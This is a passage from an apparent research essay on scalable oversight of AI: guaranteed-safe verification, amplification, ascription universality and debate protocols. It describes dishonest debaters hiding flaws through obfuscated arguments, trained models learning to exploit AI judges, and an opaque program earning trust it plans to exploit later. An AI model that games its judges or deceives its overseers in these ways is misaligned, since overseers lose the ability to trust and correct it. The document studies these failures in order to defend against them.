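- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

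The learned system can stay opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

Suppose an opaque network chooses the speed of a delivery robot, and the specification is that the robot must never hit anything. A verifier checks each proposed speed against this specification without examining how the network chose it. According to the world model, the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so from speed v it stops within v²/(2 × 2) metres. If the network proposes 3 metres per second, the robot can stop in 2.25 metres. The verifier accepts that speed if the nearest obstacle is 4 metres away. If the obstacle is 2 metres away, the verifier rejects it and the robot slows down.

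The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. On a wet floor, braking might be half as strong. The robot would then need 4.5 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle 4 metres away, even though the proof contained no mistake.

The main objection is that the world may be too complicated for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

The guarantee would include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps, but only 37% after 10,000. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs an extremely accurate model.

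Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This is a good reason to think that accurate models can exist, but the accurate model might be the one inside the AI system, where people cannot read it. They want a world model that people can understand, at least ideally, so the approach may still require explaining something that was learned. Premise 2 would then apply to the world model instead of the system that acts.

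Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over testing, where it is easy to forget the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them, instead of predicting what each person will do. If the obstacle is a person who might walk towards the robot at 2 metres per second, they could come 3 metres closer in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop. The robot would then need 5.25 metres of clear space at its original speed. With only 4 metres, it would have to slow to just under 2.5 metres per second. The more behaviours the model includes, the more useful actions the verifier has to reject,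 so a developer using this method could fall behind a less careful rival, as expected under premise 4.

A separate objection is that the specification can be hard to write. Collision is easy to define, but a chatbot's specification might have to define harmful advice. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may find actions that satisfy the substitute and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal account of what people want, and that AI systems could help to write and criticise specifications. They also recommend starting with narrow devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Their reply is convincing for narrow devices, but for a general assistant it shows only that other approaches share the problem.

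Since 2024, progress has been fastest on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of the specialised work of writing proofs, and it now does this for very large theorems and some useful software. They also noted that people need to understand only the checker, not the proof, which is how mathematicians came to accept the Riemann proof. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Faster proofs still need a specification. Nobody has an exact definition of harm, and even the Hodge conjecture, whose terms all have exact definitions, takes more than 10,000 lines to state in Lean.

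## Amplification and debate when some steps cannot be explained

People can judge what an AI system does without an exact specification if the task is simple enough for them to follow. Amplification and debate are meant to extend that judgement to harder tasks by breaking them into steps that people can check. Both have trouble when a step relies on a program nobody can explain.

### Training on answers from a team

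Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way for a human expert to train a model on questions that the expert cannot answer alone. Training repeats four steps:

1. The expert breaks a hard question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The expert combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
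4. The model learns to give that answer by itself.

An expert comparing two plans for a city's public transport might ask about cost, usefulness and risks, and then split each of these into smaller questions. The model's answers are random at first, so it learns to answer only the questions the expert can answer without help. Once it can answer those, the expert and copies of the model can answer slightly harder ones together, and the model learns from these too.

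Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, described the process to Filan as imitating a deeper and deeper tree. The first model imitates a person doing small tasks, and the second imitates a person who can consult the first model. The process approaches an ideal called HCH, in which every person can consult further people. If each person asks ten subquestions, a tree with six levels of helpers contains more than a million people, but each round of training needs only one expert and ten copies of the model.

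Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. A short program took the place of the human expert.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Times the program was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Do half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
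| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |

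The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained directly on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for direct training, because a second model learned to imitate the splitting program and did most of the splitting.

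The experiments show that a model can learn a task from decompositions alone, but not how often a decomposition exists, because a programmer already knew a correct way to split each of these tasks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not indicate whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. They were optimistic because a team of copies of the model does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the model can learn from them.

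Amplification also leaves the trained model unexplained. Christiano and colleagues point out that the model may solve a task in a completely different way from the decomposition it learned from. The method is meant to ensure good training answers, but the model could still behave differently on unusual inputs. To prevent that, an overseer has to know what the model is doing internally.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubts that people working in a tree always understand the work they do together. He asks how a long series of agents, each working for a single day and able to learn only some algebra in that time, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. They could do it by following rules that make them parts of a larger program that none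 of them understands. But their good intentions would not make that program safe, because none of them could tell whether it was doing good or harm.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful process in this way. He planned to combine agents only in ways that add ability without adding a harmful optimiser. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can decompose intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. The five tasks do not settle it because their solutions were familiar from the start.

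### Knowing as much as the program

Suppose a search has found a useful program and an overseer has to judge the program's recommendations. If the program's calculations contain relevant information that the overseer lacks, the overseer may approve a harmful recommendation. Christiano wanted a property called ascription universality, which would prevent this. An overseer has this property if, for any computation, a version of the overseer with a large enough budget is at least as well informed as that computation.

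A computation can be informed in this sense without having a mind. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of a program that outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number had been composite. An observer can reasonably ascribe to the program the belief that 113,327 is prime. Many programs allow several such interpretations, and the overseer has to be as well informed as the program under every reasonable one.

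Christiano defines "better informed" in terms of whom a third person should trust. For any quantity X, that person's expectation should satisfy

expected value of X, given both estimates = the overseer's estimate of X.

For example, if the overseer puts the chance of rain at 70% and the program's calculations imply 40%, someone who sees both numbers should settle on 70%. This makes sense only if the overseer has already taken into account whatever led the program to 40%.

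No fixed overseer can match every possible program, so the overseer's budget has to grow with the program's. Christiano hoped that, for some constant k, an idealised HCH tree with a budget of kn would be at least as well informed as a program with a budget of n. Safe oversight would then require only a fixed multiple of the system's own budget, however capable the system became.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, questioned this in the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. He thought the overseer would have to reverse engineer the program, and that the budget for this could easily grow faster than in proportion to n, or even faster than any polynomial. The difference is enormous for a program that takes a million steps:

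| How the overseer's budget grows | Steps for the overseer |
|---|---|
| 3n | 3 million |
| n² | 10^12 |
| n^(log₂ n) | about 10^120 |

The program's code may be convoluted, and understanding it may require theory that nobody has developed. Dai's example is a theorem prover that works the way Ramanujan did. To understand it, the overseer might need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and then have to recognise a rough version of it in the code.

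Neither side has a proof. Dai did not give a program whose explanation provably takes so much work, and Christiano stated the fixed multiple as a goal. He also considered practical versions in which the overseer can use the program's training data and internal activity as hints, much as ARC now hopes to follow training as it happens. These hints may reduce the work, but nobody has shown that they reduce it to a fixed multiple.

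Dai also pointed out that if the overseer understood everything the model was doing throughout training, the overseer would in effect be programming it by hand, one small step of gradient descent at a time. Ordinary programming would probably be a much more efficient way to write the same program. So the overseer has to either give up machine learning's main advantage, which is that people don't have to work out the program themselves, or accept some steps without understanding them.

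The argument is strongest if the overseer must understand each change before approving it. An overseer who can understand a change only after gradient descent has found it still benefits from the search. Checking a proposed change may also take much less work than thinking of it, as with mathematical proofs. Dai's dilemma therefore depends on how much work it takes to explain a change once the search has found it, which premise 2 addresses.

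### Rejecting what costs too much to understand

Another commenter on the Ramanujan post suggested a weaker scheme, in which the overseer gets a fixed multiple of the program's budget and treats anything it cannot understand within that limit as a problem. The scheme does not depend on every program being explainable within the limit. It caps the resources used for oversight, but the developer cannot use whatever the overseer rejects.

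How much performance a cautious developer loses depends on how many useful programs fail the test. Suppose a search finds 100 useful programs, each of which improves a system's performance by 1%. Using them all multiplies performance by 1.01^100, or about 2.7. If the overseer can understand 95 of them, the cautious developer uses only those and reaches 2.57, about 5% less. If the overseer can understand only 30, the cautious developer reaches 1.35, half as much.

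Premise 4 matters much more in the second case. A company might accept a 5% disadvantage, and a regulator could probably persuade others to do the same. Few companies would choose to be half as good as their rivals unless an agreement bound everyone. Nobody has measured what share of a modern model's abilities would pass such a test, but the difficulty of explaining even ARC's small networks suggests that today's overseers would reject many of them.

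### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate shifts much of the work from the overseer to a second AI system. One system defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a person decides who is right. The person does not have to understand the whole argument, because the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a single step that uses a standard library. Soon they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up.

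If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds can narrow a million-step argument to a single step. The original 2018 theory of debate showed that a judge with little computing power could settle extremely hard questions this way. But it assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false step.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this assumption had caused problems in debates between people. They call the problem obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long, flawed argument without either side knowing where the flaw is.

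Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but they do not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could still argue that it is prime:

1. If the number were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root.
2. Divide all the candidates up to the square root into two ranges, chosen so that the smaller factor is equally likely to be in either.
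3. Claim that neither range contains a factor.

Exactly one of the two claims about the ranges is false. The honest debater knows this but has to guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range in the same way. After 20 rounds there are 2^20 possible ranges and only one contains the factor, so the honest debater has about a one in a million chance of reaching it. In every other case the judge sees a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins. Even if the judge could examine 1,000 of the ranges, the chance of finding the false claim would be only about 0.1%.

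The honest debater can offer a proof that the fast test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof also contains a mistake, and that nobody knows where. If the judge checks one step of each argument, both steps will almost certainly be correct.

A judge might notice that searching for factors is harder than checking a proof about a test, so Barnes and Christiano do not consider this example a serious threat. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, which were about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. It seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one for every question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long, and two that they drew out had about 30 parts each when less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

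Writing out every step would solve the problem for short arguments, since a checker could check each one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long to write out, even if the AI system's own version is short. For example, if the number of steps in the version people can judge is the square of the number in the system's version, a million steps become 10^12.

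This is a form of premise 2. An expert may be sure of an answer from long experience with similar problems, while any argument a layperson could follow has a completely different structure. The expert's experience then doesn't help to find the false step in that argument. Barnes explained in the comments that amplification has the same weakness. A question can be split into subquestions the model cannot answer, and the overseer may be unable to tell this from a good split without going through the whole tree of subquestions.

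### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that an honest critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, makes a claim. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities:

1. The estimator gives a probability that the prover's claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
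3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. The prover gains points if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction it named, and loses points if the difference is in the opposite direction.
5. The prover chooses the subclaim whose probability seems most wrong, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
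6. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces the estimator's new probability.

The score in each round is

direction × (new probability − old probability),

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Later rounds count for more, so an estimator cannot profit from lying early and telling the truth at the end. The prover also receives a small reward at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first probability.

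Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true, and neither side can tell which one is false. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. The original claim still has a probability of zero, so the prover gains nothing in that round. The subclaim the prover chooses next is probably true, in which case the estimator's probability for it is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides a flaw the same way again, the next error is at most one percentage point. The estimator therefore loses very little by treating the flaw's location as uncertain.

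This new rule makes an honest prover's task harder. If a correct proof has 1,000 necessary steps, a dishonest estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right, claim that exactly one is wrong, and conclude that the theorem is false. Each probability is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover has almost nothing to challenge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. A small ρ means the conclusion does not depend heavily on any one subclaim.

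| Argument | Errors that would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides | 17 | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides | 1 | 50 |
| A proof with 1,000 necessary steps | 1 | 1,000 |

In the first row, if each of the 66 studies has a 1% chance of being wrong, an average of 0.66 will be wrong. Overturning the majority requires at least 17 to be wrong at once, which can happen at most 0.66/17, or about 4%, of the time.

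The condition excludes long chains of reasoning and close votes, even when they are correct and the prover can defend every step. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments of this kind, so the condition errs on the side of caution. Developers would lose some true answers, which matters for premise 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using systems such as Lean to check mathematical subclaims, and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

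The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. This excludes a prover that has learned to give right answers but cannot support them with subclaims it can answer. The protocol reduces the problem of obfuscated arguments, but it does not explain how an unexplained skill works.

The theorem proves that a good estimator exists for each prover, but it does not guarantee that training will find one. The proof constructs the estimator by a form of gradient descent that uses the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody has in a real debate. Training might still find a good estimator some other way. The estimator's size also includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026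 version corrects the definition.

### Simpler rules and unreliable judges

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. After the first debater splits a claim into subclaims, the second either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or chooses a subclaim to examine.

Suppose the first debater falsely claims that a majority of 99 papers support a conclusion, and says that 66 do. At most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 must be false examples. If the second debater picks one of the 66 at random, there is about a 26% chance that it is false. A debater who claims only 50 supporting papers loses immediately, because a single error would change the result.

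If the argument has five levels, each with ρ = 4, the second debater follows false claims all the way down in at least one debate in 4^5, or 1,024. Checking every subclaim would take 99^5 checks, or about 9.5 billion. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does, which was not true of the earlier protocol.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions one at a time. The limit holds for each problem, not just the hardest ones, so further progress would have to use some structure in how people judge.

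These theories describe what debaters should do once they know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters can learn this from the judge's verdicts. They construct cases in which two opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The opponents may fail because each tries to win rather than draw out useful verdicts.

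Errors by the judge can also do more damage than in ordinary learning. For some problems, if debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, they will make at least roughly d × k mistakes with a judge that gives k wrong verdicts. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. A learner that sees labels directly could make as few as about 140 on a problem of similar difficulty.

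Lechner and colleagues also think an AI system's advantage over a person is more likely to come from facts it has learned about the world than from greater computing power, as is usually assumed. If so, the most important disagreements may be about knowledge the systems learned from data, and they may have no argument for it that a judge can follow step by step.

### Debate experiments with language models

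Training models to debate took several years to show a benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first paper to report that this training made judges more accurate. But as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out, most positive results come from experiments in which the judge could not see the reference material. A debater can then help the judge just by quoting that material, without having to make a difficult argument understandable.

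Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives stronger evidence, using mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model was trained to score well with an AI judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy rose and then fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge. Training with debate reduced this exploitation, and both the scores and the accuracy rose.

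Other recent results are mixed:

- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat a single adviser on code, logic and mathematics only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.
- *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports that training on debates gave more accurate answers, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.
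- *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* describes tests in which the debaters produced several candidate answers or arguments and kept the best. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit. Improving both sides worked no better than improving the proposer against a fixed critic, within the margin of error.

The last result suggests that much of the benefit may come from having any competent critic, and less from the contest between two improving opponents that the theory relies on.

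In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models with prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained negative or near zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Larger models, with up to eight billion parameters, did not clearly improve either.

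These failures are weak evidence against the protocol because the models were small by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments. But the failures do show that an equilibrium that is good in theory may be hard to reach through training.

Irving, one of the inventors of debate, thinks that most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. A good test needs questions that strong models can answer, and false arguments whose flaws those models cannot find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for a convincing safety case.

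### Trusting a method because of its record

Amplification and debate can still use a method that nobody can explain if they treat its past results as evidence. In amplification, one of the overseer's subquestions can be how often the method has been right. In debate, one side can claim that a program passed a hold-out test, and the other can check the results. Christiano expects a good overseer to accept this kind of evidence.

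Stable arguments can include many steps that rest only on such a record. Suppose 66 of 99 studies truly support a conclusion, and an opaque program assesses each study with at most a 1% chance of error. The program will get the majority wrong at most about 4% of the time. But if an argument needs 1,000 steps to all be correct, and each has an independent 1% chance of error, it almost certainly contains at least one mistake.

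The record directly supports only claims like those already tested. Suppose a theorem prover suggests many statements, and mathematicians have proved every one they could check. That is good evidence about the next statement of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about statements nobody can check. The same applies to the forecasting method with the large matrix, because people tested its forecasts but not the rest of the matrix.

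Christiano replies that an overseer can compare explanations of the program's success. One hypothesis is that all the program's statements are true, and another is that they are true only where people can check them. Both fit the record perfectly, but the second adds a condition. If simpler hypotheses deserve more weight, the overseer should favour the first and can then place some trust in untested statements.

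The strength of this argument depends on how much simpler the first hypothesis is. Suppose these are the only two hypotheses, and each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its initial probability. If the second hypothesis is ten bits longer, the first has a probability of about 99.9%. If the second is only one bit longer, the first has a probability of about 67%. More successful tests would not change either figure, because both hypotheses predict the same results.

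Sometimes a trained system designs a new method and has good reasons to expect it to work before anyone tests it. Christiano thought this case was easier, because an overseer who knows everything the system knows also has those reasons. He was more worried about programs that a search selected only because they work.

The hardest case is a program that gives correct answers to gain trust it intends to exploit later. This aim explains its record of correct answers as well as honesty does, and a program with this aim may not take much longer to describe than an honest one. In a debate, an opponent could raise this suspicion about any unexplained program, and a judge who had only the record could not tell when the suspicion was justified.
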